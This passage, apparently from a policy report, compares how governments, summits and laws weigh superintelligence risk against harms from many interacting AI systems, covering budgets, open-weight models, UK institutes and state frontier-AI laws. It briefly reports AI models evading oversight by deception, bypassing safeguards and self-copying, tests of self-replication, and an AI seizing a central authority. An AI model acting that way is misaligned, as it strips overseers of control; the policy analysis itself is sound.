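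An obvious objection to Kasirzadeh's scenario is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity recovered. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. But the world also recovered from COVID-19, partly because connected countries could share vaccines and knowledge. Her scenario makes a terrible catastrophe plausible but doesn't show that it would be permanent. That may be enough for policy, since a government would want to prevent the catastrophe either way. She also allows for a weaker version of her hypothesis that concerns catastrophes in general.

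Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She answers that ignoring the complexity would be worse, and proposes monitoring for early warning signs and critical thresholds. But she leaves setting those thresholds to others, and admits that it's unclear which signals would show that one was near. A regulator couldn't do much with her proposal until somebody identifies those signals.

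If she is right, work on disinformation or cybersecurity is also work on existential risk, though she says that some present harms don't matter to human survival. Work on superintelligence would still be needed, because a decisive catastrophe would still be possible.

### A joint statement

In 2025 two groups that people often treat as opposites tried to find out how much they disagreed. Three people who wrote *AI 2027*, and who expect AI to transform the world within a decade, attended or later joined discussions with Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect change over decades. At a two-day workshop that July, participants from both sides looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote the first draft of a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which the magazine *Asterisk*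 published in November.

The signatories agree that nobody has solved alignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. Current systems should therefore not autonomously control nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should test models during and after training, and whistleblowers need stronger protection. Governments should build their own expertise. The signatories also agree that a rapid, secret improvement in AI would be dangerous, so governments should watch for one.

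Most of their disagreements are about what they call strong AGI, or "humans in the cloud", meaning AI that can do almost everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply.

| Question | *AI 2027* | *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|
| When will strong AGI arrive? | Median estimates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 | Not any time soon |
| What would it take to build? | AI that automates AI research | Long feedback from the real world, which limits the pace |
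| Would other controls work if alignment failed? | For weaker systems, but not for strong AGI | They would help to manage the effects of AI |

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that if strong AGI is in use within the decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. This addresses one of Stix and Maas's worries, because everyone knows where this agreement is likely to fail, though nobody knows when.

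The agreement has produced little US federal law so far. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan noted that there was still no concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or protection for safety researchers. Both camps support these measures, so disagreement between the camps can't explain the delay.

### The missing quadrant

Narayanan's position has changed considerably since 2023, when he helped argue that avoiding extinction from AI was not an urgent priority. In a July 2024 essay, listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *The newsletter at a glance*, he and Kapoor called estimates of existential risk too unreliable to inform policy. When Hoes and Gilardi published their experiments in 2025, he wrote that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. In a July 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan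 on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he included existential threats among valid worries and said he was glad people were researching them.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, on 10 November. They explain its outlook with a two-by-two chart. The vertical axis shows how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. At the top left are people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. They include many AI executives and, more surprisingly, some of their fiercest critics, who want to slow AI down because they share that expectation. At the bottom right are people who treat present institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around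 them. The new lab is at the top right, among those who take both AI's potential and the bottlenecks seriously, a group its founders consider small.

Kapoor and colleagues illustrate the chart with medicine. Someone at the top left expects superintelligence to cure nearly every disease soon, and someone at the bottom right replies that clinical trials take years, often without taking the argument further. Kapoor and colleagues want to go on to ask whether trials could become faster without becoming less safe.

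The chart does not quite fit everyone it's meant to describe. AI Futures Project, for instance, accepts that hospitals and courts have bottlenecks but sees few inside AI companies. Its disagreement is about where the bottlenecks are and doesn't come from ignoring them.

Kapoor and colleagues' position has also changed less than their tone suggests. They still expect human organisations to set the pace, still call alignment only one defence among several, and still consider resilience the most neglected. But they now plan to measure progress towards AI that improves itself. They report that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced, and they intend to repeat such tests as models improve. This may be the most useful part of the announcement for a government, because better evidence about which future is coming would help it decide how to divide its money.

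Defence and security researchers have reached similar positions by another route. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, a RAND Corporation paper, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that humanity can gain the benefits of AI only if people keep meaningful agency as they live alongside AI systems, and only if rival powers have a security arrangement stable enough to make that possible. Each condition depends on the other. Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese translation of the paper for a centre at Fudan University, highlighted its point that neither Washington nor Beijing, despite their rivalry, wants to lose the power to decide its own future. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also from RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend measures that would help avoid strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than trying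 to win the race to advanced AI or slow it.

### Dividing a budget

"Both" doesn't mean "equally", and a simple model shows how much depends on the weights. A government has ten units to spend. It puts *x* into the risk from a single powerful AI and the remaining 10 − *x* into risks from human-machine systems. Suppose the benefit of each programme grows with the square root of spending, so that four times the money does twice as much good. The weights *a* and *b* stand for how much a given effort against each risk is worth, considering how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and how far the effort would reduce it. The government wants to maximise

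a√x + b√(10 − x).

At the best split, moving a little money either way makes no difference, so a/(2√x) = b/(2√(10 − x)). Rearranging and squaring gives x/(10 − x) = a²/b².

| Weights (a to b) | Single powerful AI | Human-machine systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 to 1 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 to 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 to 1 | 9.9 | 0.1 |

Reversing the weights of the two risks reverses their shares of the spending. Spending everything on one risk is right only if the other has a weight of zero, because the first small amount spent on any risk does so much good. Giving superintelligence a weight of zero would require near-certainty that it will never exist, and Evans and colleagues claim only that it may never exist. CNAS (2025), a security policy think tank, likewise argues that uncertainty about whether such AI is possible doesn't excuse policymakers from taking precautions.

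However, the model supports the case for addressing both risks less strongly than its proponents might hope. With weights of 10 to 1, neglecting the smaller risk completely would lower the total benefit by only about 0.5%. Someone can agree that both risks deserve attention and still give one of them almost none, so most of the disagreement is about how much weight each risk should get.

Many programmes achieve nothing until they reach a certain size, which would change this result. A government laboratory, for example, can't test frontier models before it has hired specialists and bought computing power. Suppose the weights are 2 to 1 and the first three units spent on the smaller risk only cover such set-up costs. Dividing the other seven units in the best way yields a total benefit of about 5.9, whereas putting all ten into the larger risk yields about 6.3. With these weights, the government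 should concentrate on the larger risk whenever the set-up cost exceeds two units. This may be a good reason for a small country to join another country's testing programme instead of starting its own.

Some measures help against both risks. Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* recommends measures that raise the level of ability an AI would need to disempower humanity, including ways to shut down dangerous systems quickly and training that helps key officials resist bribery and blackmail. That training would also be useful against ordinary criminals with AI tools. If the two risks are weighted equally, spending ten units on a shared measure yields more than spending five on a specialised measure for each risk, provided the shared measure is more than half as effective against each risk as the specialised one. At 80% effectiveness, the shared measure yields about 5.7,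 compared with 4.5 for the split.

Shared measures would therefore be good value for money, but they may be underfunded. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that current policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect the capacity to coordinate a response when prevention fails, because everyone benefits a little from that capacity while a few organisations bear the cost. Drawing on nuclear safety and pandemic planning, Mengesha proposes commitments made in advance, shared protocols, and permanent bodies where the responsible organisations meet.

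Finally, work on one risk can undo work on the other. If the two risks are weighted equally and each unit spent on either cancels more than half a unit of work on the other, an even split does less good than focusing on one. If each unit cancels three quarters of a unit, for example, the split yields a benefit of about 2.2, compared with 3.2 for focusing on one. Policymakers would then need to choose one risk or find measures that conflict less.

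### Open or restricted models

The clearest conflict of this kind is over open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download and modify. In 2021, Stix and Maas hoped that both camps could agree on more caution in spreading AI research. By October 2026, a closely related question had become a public fight, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of *MIT Technology Review*'s account. Jensen Huang of Nvidia wanted the United States to develop more open models, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured a more cautious approach.

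The best argument for restricting open releases is that nobody can reverse them. Anthropic screens requests to its closed models for signs of hacking or biological weapons work, and it can close a user's account. Neither is possible with a model on somebody's own computer, and researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to obey harmful requests. Restriction also gives defenders time. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. That can be enough time to repair a power grid's software.

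The best case for openness is about who holds power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, cited in *MIT Technology Review*, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* adds that they make it harder for a government to interfere with people's access to information. Defenders also need good tools. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that programs far better than any person at finding certain software flaws have been freely available for years and became a standard part of cyberdefence. They admit that attackers had the advantage in the early days of the internet, when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

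The 2026 attack on Hugging Face complicates the case for restriction. According to Philip Rathle, a technology executive cited in Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*, Hugging Face used open models to defend itself against agents from OpenAI, a closed developer, because it couldn't get access to sufficiently capable frontier models. But if an equally capable open model had been available to everyone, other attackers could have used it too.

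Commercial interests affect both sides. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* quotes Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, who thinks that many safety warnings are sincere but that cheap open models threaten the companies issuing those warnings. On the other side, Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run open models.

The conflict is mostly limited to misuse. The LessWrong post *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) calls self-improving AI the biggest danger and wants governments to stop frontier development, but sees no need to ban open models for that purpose. It argues that open models aren't capable enough to begin improving themselves, and that the research would need far more computing power than smaller laboratories have. danielms works for a company that serves open models, which is a reason for some scepticism,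 but the argument is plausible for now. It becomes weaker if open models stay only a few months behind frontier ones, because others might then be able to download a self-improving AI soon after a frontier company has one, although they would still need the computing power.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a compromise in which American laboratories would get the antitrust exemption they want so that they can cooperate on security. In exchange, they would release capable open versions of their models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators had checked the risks. The institute acknowledges that there may be only a narrow range of models strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and still safe enough to publish. The evaluators would also have to find every serious danger before release, including those that appear only after someone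 retrains the model. Still, a government could use the planned delay to give defenders such as hospitals and utilities early access, and postpone a release if they weren't ready.

### One controller or many

A second conflict is over who should be in charge. Kasirzadeh thinks the danger from a superintelligence calls for centralised control, with international monitoring of advanced AI and coordinated emergency powers, much as with nuclear weapons. Accumulating harms instead call for many separate bodies that watch particular sectors and share what they find.

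The case for central control is strongest where a single failure is enough to cause disaster. If ten developers each have an independent 2% chance of losing control of a dangerous AI in a given year, the chance that at least one will is about 18%. Care at nine companies doesn't prevent a disaster at the tenth, so somebody needs the authority to stop all ten. A company that volunteers to slow down also loses customers unless its rivals have to slow down too.

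Dispersed control works best when only one regulator needs to succeed. If ten regulators each have only a 20% chance of noticing a dangerous pattern, the chance that at least one notices is about 89%, provided they don't all rely on the same AI to look for it. Regulators close to a problem may also understand it better. For example, a hospital regulator knows what a normal order of saline looks like. And if a central authority is mistaken, corrupt or influenced by the companies it regulates, there may be no other body with the power to correct it.

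An authority powerful enough to stop any AI project in the world would be a tempting target for a would-be dictator, or for an AI that wanted to remove its competitors. Without such an authority, though, it might be impossible to stop a reckless developer in time.

Kasirzadeh proposes combining the two approaches in tiers, with central oversight of advanced AI development and dispersed monitoring of everything else. This is sensible up to a point, and it resembles how countries assign nuclear materials and hospital hygiene to different bodies. But the same AI model can fall under both tiers. If the central authority ordered a company to switch off a model that thousands of hospitals were using, the order might prevent one disaster and cause another. Before giving anyone that power, a government would have to decide who could overrule the order, how quickly, and what the hospitals would use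 in the meantime.

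## How have governments and summits divided their attention?

Since 2023, governments have mostly made small choices about AI safety, such as what to put on a summit's agenda, what to call an institute, and which risks to list in a declaration. They have rarely had to make harder ones, such as who may switch off a model that hospitals depend on. The small choices show which dangers ministers wanted to be seen tackling, though the declarations are not binding. This section starts with Britain, which hosted the first summit and has since changed its emphasis several times.

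### Bletchley Park

In November 2023 about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society met at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for participants, limited the scope to misuse of the most capable models, for example in biological or cyber attacks, and loss of control over them. The organisers denied playing down misinformation, bias or mass automation. They thought national governments and existing international bodies, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, could deal with those problems better.

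That is a sensible reason for a narrow agenda, provided the other bodies address what it leaves out. A virus designed with AI would cross borders, while a country can fix its own benefits software. But misinformation and automation also cross borders, and the argument depended on Britain's own work on bias going well.

The summit was a little broader than its stated scope. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a record of the first day's discussions, lists eight roundtables. Four covered risks from misuse, unpredictable leaps in ability, loss of control, and the integration of AI into society. The other four covered what developers, national policymakers, international bodies and scientists should do.

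The group on loss of control agreed that current models posed no existential risk and that nobody knew whether systems able to escape human control were possible. But it thought there was too little evidence to rule them out, and it was willing to consider pausing some frontier development. The group on society used stronger language, describing known risks as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". It proposed fairly ordinary remedies, such as clarifying how privacy and liability law apply to AI and using public procurement to set standards. It also wanted tests that follow a whole workflow in its real setting, which is close to what a researcher on human-machine social systems would ask for.

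Counting roundtables probably understates how much the summit considered the many-agent view. The group on loss of control also worried about overreliance and thought people should never hand certain decisions to an AI. *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the summit, described two routes to loss of control: people might increasingly hand control to misaligned systems, or future systems might actively reduce human control. The first route is closer to gradual disempowerment than to Good's intelligence explosion.

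Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals wrote to Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, calling it "a missed opportunity" that marginalised the workers and communities AI affects most, according to *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023). In a passage quoted by UNI Global Union, they also objected that the event was held behind closed doors and focused too much on "remote 'existential risks'". Some civil society groups did attend, and in CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023) they asked for regulation of well-established harms, including those from software that manages workers or decides who receives benefits.

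### The Lords ask for a rebalance

Three months later, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee agreed with part of the criticism, concluding in *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) that the government had moved too far towards a narrow view of "high-stakes AI safety".

Their main evidence was how the government's AI bodies changed during 2023. In April the government gave £100 million to a new taskforce meant to build up British AI and encourage its adoption. Ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute, while its original work on adoption and national capability moved elsewhere in the department. That summer, the government also disbanded its AI Council and the advisory board of its Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

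This is some of the best evidence that concern about advanced AI displaced other work inside a government, though a good part of that work was industrial policy, which isn't what most critics had in mind. The minister, Viscount Camrose, said he had closed the two boards to make advice more agile. The government's chief scientific adviser thought the work was still balanced and only the rhetoric had changed. The committee found other programmes, including a £400,000 competition on fairness. That is far less than the £100 million the institute had for its first two financial years, although the competition wasn't the government's only spending on responsible AI.

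The same party and prime minister were in office throughout the shift in 2023, so a change of government can't explain it. New evidence is a better explanation, since ChatGPT and its successors had surprised almost everyone. Ian Hogarth, who led the taskforce, told the committee that the national security problems were urgent and had to come before the opportunities. The Open Data Institute instead blamed big technology companies for shaping the summit's agenda. Hosting the first summit also gave Britain a prominent role in a field that American companies dominated. The timeline doesn't show how much each of these factors mattered.

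The committee mostly wanted to shift attention towards commercial opportunity. It recommended more computing power, better skills and more support for university spin-outs, as well as faster action on disinformation, discrimination and copyright. It still wanted policy to address severe risks, and called for mandatory tests of the riskiest models. It defined a catastrophe as an event causing more than 1,000 British deaths and tens of billions in damage, and asked the institute to work out the warning signs of one, because nobody had agreed on any.

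The committee wanted only existential risk to get less attention. It thought it almost certain that no existential disaster would happen within three years and highly likely that none would within ten. The three-year forecast has nearly expired and looks likely to hold, but the ten-year one looks less secure after the acceleration of 2026. The committee's baseline scenario for an existential disaster starts with people gradually building AI into important systems for political, economic or military advantage. So by treating existential risk as a distraction, the committee gave less weight to one of the most serious ways a human-machine social system could fail.

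### From safety to security

Labour won the election of July 2024 after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. More than a year later it had still not introduced a bill, a delay criticised in the LabourList opinion piece *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025).

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to a House of Commons committee that the new name better reflected the institute's work on weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government added that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, quoted in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government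 agency drops focus on bias in AI*, feared that a whole range of harms would go unaddressed, since it was unclear whether anyone else would deal with them.

The institute kept working on worries about superintelligence, though its new name looked like a retreat from them. In December 2025 it published results on whether AI models could copy themselves across the internet. The models' success rate on these tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. The institute thought the models would probably still fail in real conditions, and had not seen any try to copy themselves without being asked. Research on the risks of a single powerful AI therefore survived the change, while officials explicitly ruled out work on bias. The institute still did some work on social questions by studying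 political persuasion. Hogarth, by then its chair, insisted that the focus had been on security from the start. If so, the institute lost few projects, and the main change was in what the government promised.

Industrial policy explains the removal of bias better than new evidence or the change of government does. Nobody in the government argued that bias had become less serious, and Labour's manifesto pointed towards more regulation. Kyle said the changes would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy", and Fortune noted that this resembled the American position that governments should not be too risk-averse. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* also points out that the announcement came three days after a summit in Paris. The British government could probably still expect to work with the new US administration on security.

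### Burnham's Manchester Compact

Shortly before Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, Manthorpe reported in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question* that AI was not a priority for Burnham. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching a tipping point at which AI could improve itself without human direction.

He wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" when Britain hosts its summit in November 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails:

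- people can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham based his warning on a letter from the AI Security Institute, which was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* describes some of the research behind this. The length of cyber tasks that AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, but by February it was doubling in under five. At the faster rate, tasks become more than five times as long in a year, rather than almost three times.

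New evidence explains this shift better than it explains the others, because the same prime minister moved AI from the margins to the top of his international agenda in about four months, without an election in between. However, a cyberattack had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before. Burnham said that AI tools had enabled it, and that reports of AI-assisted attacks in November exceeded those of the previous six months combined, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The attack would have drawn his attention whatever the institute thought about self-improving AI.

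The guardrails put human control first, and the other three would help against either kind of danger. None deals directly with what happens when many individually acceptable systems interact, as when rival pricing agents learn to keep prices high. The government's spending is somewhat broader than its principles. The Budget added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, which should help against attacks from any kind of system.

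Burnham is taking this agenda to the G20, which has a different tradition. Turobov (2025), in *The G20’s Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race*, analysed 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that they consistently treated AI as a shared economic and social project. For example, Italy's presidency connected AI to labour rights, and Brazil's raised algorithmic bias in hiring. In November 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, proposed a global compact of his own. According to Outlook India's *Modi Calls For Global AI Compact And Human-Centred Tech At G20*, it would require human oversight, transparency and safety by design, and restrict the use of AI for deepfakes, crime and terrorism. Modi's proposals are similar enough to Burnham's that the two lists could be combined.

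The United States is probably the main obstacle. In September 2026, President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The summits after Bletchley gradually shifted their attention away from loss of control. In Seoul, in May 2024, leaders named safety, innovation and inclusion as interdependent goals. Their ministers, however, were more specific about loss of control than the Bletchley Declaration had been, warning that a model might evade human oversight by deceiving people, bypassing its safeguards or copying itself without permission.

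The organisers of the Paris summit in February 2025 dropped "safety" from the title, naming it the AI Action Summit. The final statement covered access to AI, the future of work, market concentration and energy use, and welcomed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on workplaces. It mentioned safety mostly by referring to the earlier summits and did not discuss loss of control. Britain and the United States declined to sign. The British government complained that the statement gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

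In February 2026 New Delhi hosted the AI Impact Summit, whose theme was "Welfare for all, Happiness for all". Its declaration covered seven subjects, including skills, access to computing power, science and trustworthy AI.

| Summit | Loss of control | Work, rights and institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | One of two risks in the official scope | One of four roundtables on risk |
| Seoul, 2024 | Ministers describe deception and self-copying | Inclusion is one of three goals |
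| Paris, 2025 | Not discussed | Work, market power, access and energy are central |
| New Delhi, 2026 | No heading of its own | Skills, access and social benefits are central |

The change between Seoul and Paris seems to reflect the choice of host, since no scientific finding explains it. Less than two weeks before Paris, an international panel of experts had published its first full report on AI safety, which treated loss of control as a disputed but serious possibility. France wanted investment in its AI industry, and President Macron used the summit to announce about €109 billion. India wanted poorer countries to share in AI's benefits. It had good reason to, because according to a United Nations finding cited in Business Standard's *An AI compact*, more than 100 countries, mostly in the Global South, took part in none of the major initiatives on AI governance.

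The Paris and New Delhi summits show that an international meeting can put social questions first. But their documents were mainly about who gets access to AI and who benefits from it. Those questions are very important, but a separate question is what happens when thousands of agents trade, negotiate or advise officials at the same time.

### Lists with room for both

Expert bodies have covered both kinds of danger more easily than summits have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which grew out of a decision at Bletchley, sorts risks into three groups. Misuse includes crime, manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks include effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices. This scheme resembles the older distinction between misuse, accident and structure.

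The systemic group in the 2025 edition also included market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright, but the 2026 edition focused on risks that emerge at the frontier of AI's abilities. This is a reasonable way to keep a long report manageable, but it leaves out market concentration, which matters for human-machine social systems because it can make everyone dependent on the same few models.

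China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee first published in 2024, also covers both. It separates risks in the technology itself from risks in how it is used, and a 2025 revision added indirect effects on society, such as changes in employment. The framework also warns that people could lose control of advanced AI. It lists AI's influence on public opinion as a risk, and the Chinese government, which censors its critics, has its own interest in limiting that influence. More official attention to social systems may therefore either protect people or increase the state's control over them.

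The United Nations has the widest membership. In August 2025 its General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where all member states can discuss the panel's findings. The panel's mandate covers AI's opportunities, risks and effects in general, so it can study both superintelligence and labour markets. But the mandate excludes military uses, where rival AI systems reacting quickly to each other could do some of the worst damage.

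It costs these bodies little to add another risk to a list, so agendas, budgets and staff are better evidence of priorities.

### What officials themselves worry about

Surveys of policymakers are much rarer than surveys of the public. The most useful is *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, by Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025). They asked 524 elected local officials in spring 2022 and another 504 in May and June 2023 what AI would do between 2025 and 2050.

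The officials worried most about surveillance, which 83% expected to increase. Majorities also expected more misinformation (69%), more political polarisation (59%) and a weaker American democracy (53%), while 48% expected fewer jobs. Many were unsure, especially about discrimination and war. These worries are mostly about how people and institutions will use AI, so they fit the many-agent picture better than the single-agent one.

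However, the survey's list of 17 outcomes did not include loss of control, so the results don't show how officials would have ranked it. Most of the officials also thought their local government was unlikely to make decisions about AI in the next few years, so their answers may be a poor guide to what national ministers think.

The survey's second wave ran from 9 May to 20 June 2023, overlapping with the extinction statement and the news coverage that followed. If alarm about superintelligence had distracted these officials, their concern about surveillance, misinformation or jobs might have fallen. Support for regulating AI rose, particularly among Republicans, but Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change in any of the expected effects. This agrees with the experiments on ordinary readers, though it is weak evidence because the survey had no comparison group and could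 have missed a small shift.

There is less evidence for later years. In December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians called for stricter rules on AI, and some compared superintelligence to nuclear weapons, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. They had joined a campaign by the pressure group Control AI, so their number is weak evidence of what the typical MP thinks. In the same week, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said she was "especially worried" about teenagers using chatbots.

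### What replaced the alarm

In the first half of 2025, the US and British governments both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI institutes. That period was a rough test of whether planning for superintelligence had been taking governments' attention away from human-machine social systems. If it had, those systems should have received more of it when officials lost interest in superintelligence.

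The US government gave social systems no more attention when it turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists the center's new tasks as supporting American companies, setting voluntary standards, and looking for threats from foreign AI and from cyber, biological and chemical misuse. Work on discrimination or jobs was not among the new priorities. The change of government is the obvious explanation, since Trump had already revoked his predecessor's policy on AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the move as freeing innovators from "censorship and regulations".

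Official interest in powerful AI returned in September 2026, but social systems again received little attention. Company leaders signed a voluntary accord at the White House, promising to monitor their models' abilities and alignment and to commission outside audits. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) reports that the accord lists cyber, biological and chemical threats and unauthorised access as areas needing safeguards. At the same meeting, Trump announced that federal agencies would call AI "Super Intelligence". TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* explains that, for now, the new term covers the same technologies as the old one. Counts of the word "superintelligence" in American documents from late 2026 will therefore include many mentions unrelated to machines smarter than people.

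Britain had a better result, although it took more than a year. In June 2026 the government held its first AI Adoption Summit with companies and trade unions. The government promised workers a say in how their employers introduce AI and set up an institute under the economist Simon Johnson to track AI's effects on jobs and growth, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Government to partner with tech companies, trade unions and industry leaders*. These are modest versions of the policies the misdirection argument supports, since good data from employers could reveal patterns across many workplaces.

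But these measures came from a policy of economic growth. Kendall (2026) said in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* that the aim was for Britain to adopt AI faster than any other G7 country, and most of the package's £200 million was for helping businesses use it. Two months earlier, the think tank IPPR had criticised British policy for concentrating on speed and neglecting who would benefit. The government also didn't have to give up its research on loss of control to involve the unions, since the AI Security Institute continued it throughout.

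## Which risks do AI laws regulate?

A law attaches duties and penalties to the risks it covers, so laws are better evidence of a government's priorities than summit declarations. Most AI laws and bills regulate either companies that develop very powerful models or a particular use of AI, such as hiring. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois now do both. Very few provisions anywhere deal with harm that arises from interactions between systems, and the clearest ones come from competition and financial law.

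### Europe's two tracks

The EU AI Act of 2024 began as a law about uses of AI. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and lawmakers later hurried to add rules for generative models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The Act therefore has one track for uses and another for generative models.

One track covers high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, exams, public benefits and policing. Companies that supply AI for these purposes have to manage its risks, check its training data, keep logs and make human oversight possible, regardless of the model's size. An employer who uses such a system also has duties, such as assigning a competent person to oversee it.

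The other track covers general-purpose models. Developers must document all of these models. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, but the developer can try to show that it doesn't. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold because of its abilities or its number of users.

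The second track covers risks from powerful models, including risks that don't involve superintelligence. The Act's preamble mentions loss of control, models that copy themselves, discrimination and disinformation. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 narrows the list to four risks that developers should always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

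The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine their developers a year later. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but that year the EU's Parliament and governments agreed amendments that delay them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. So Europe's rules for powerful models already apply, but many of its rules for everyday uses don't yet. The Commission's reasons for the delay were late technical standards and the burden on companies, not fear of superintelligence, so the delay doesn't clearly support the distraction hypothesis.

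### From Biden's order to Newsom's veto

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. Companies training larger models had to tell the federal government about the training, their safety tests and their protection against theft. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10²³. The order's sections on bias, fraud and jobs mostly told federal agencies to write guidance. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

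California came close to passing a much stricter law in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Their developers would have needed a safety plan, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. The state attorney general could have sued if a model caused a disaster, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Myrow (2024), in *California could be the first state to require standards*, reported that the bill was one of dozens on AI that session, including others on political deepfakes, biased decisions and children's data. She also quoted Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, who objected that providers of a general-purpose technology couldn't know what the law required of them.

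Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He argued that it could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, or more so. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions. A legislature could meet the first objection by regulating more models, but meeting the second would require rules about how models are used, which is much closer to what critics of the single-agent picture want.

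### Three state laws

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the 10²⁶ threshold and so doesn't cover smaller models. It requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have. Developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise safety concerns. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

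New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028.

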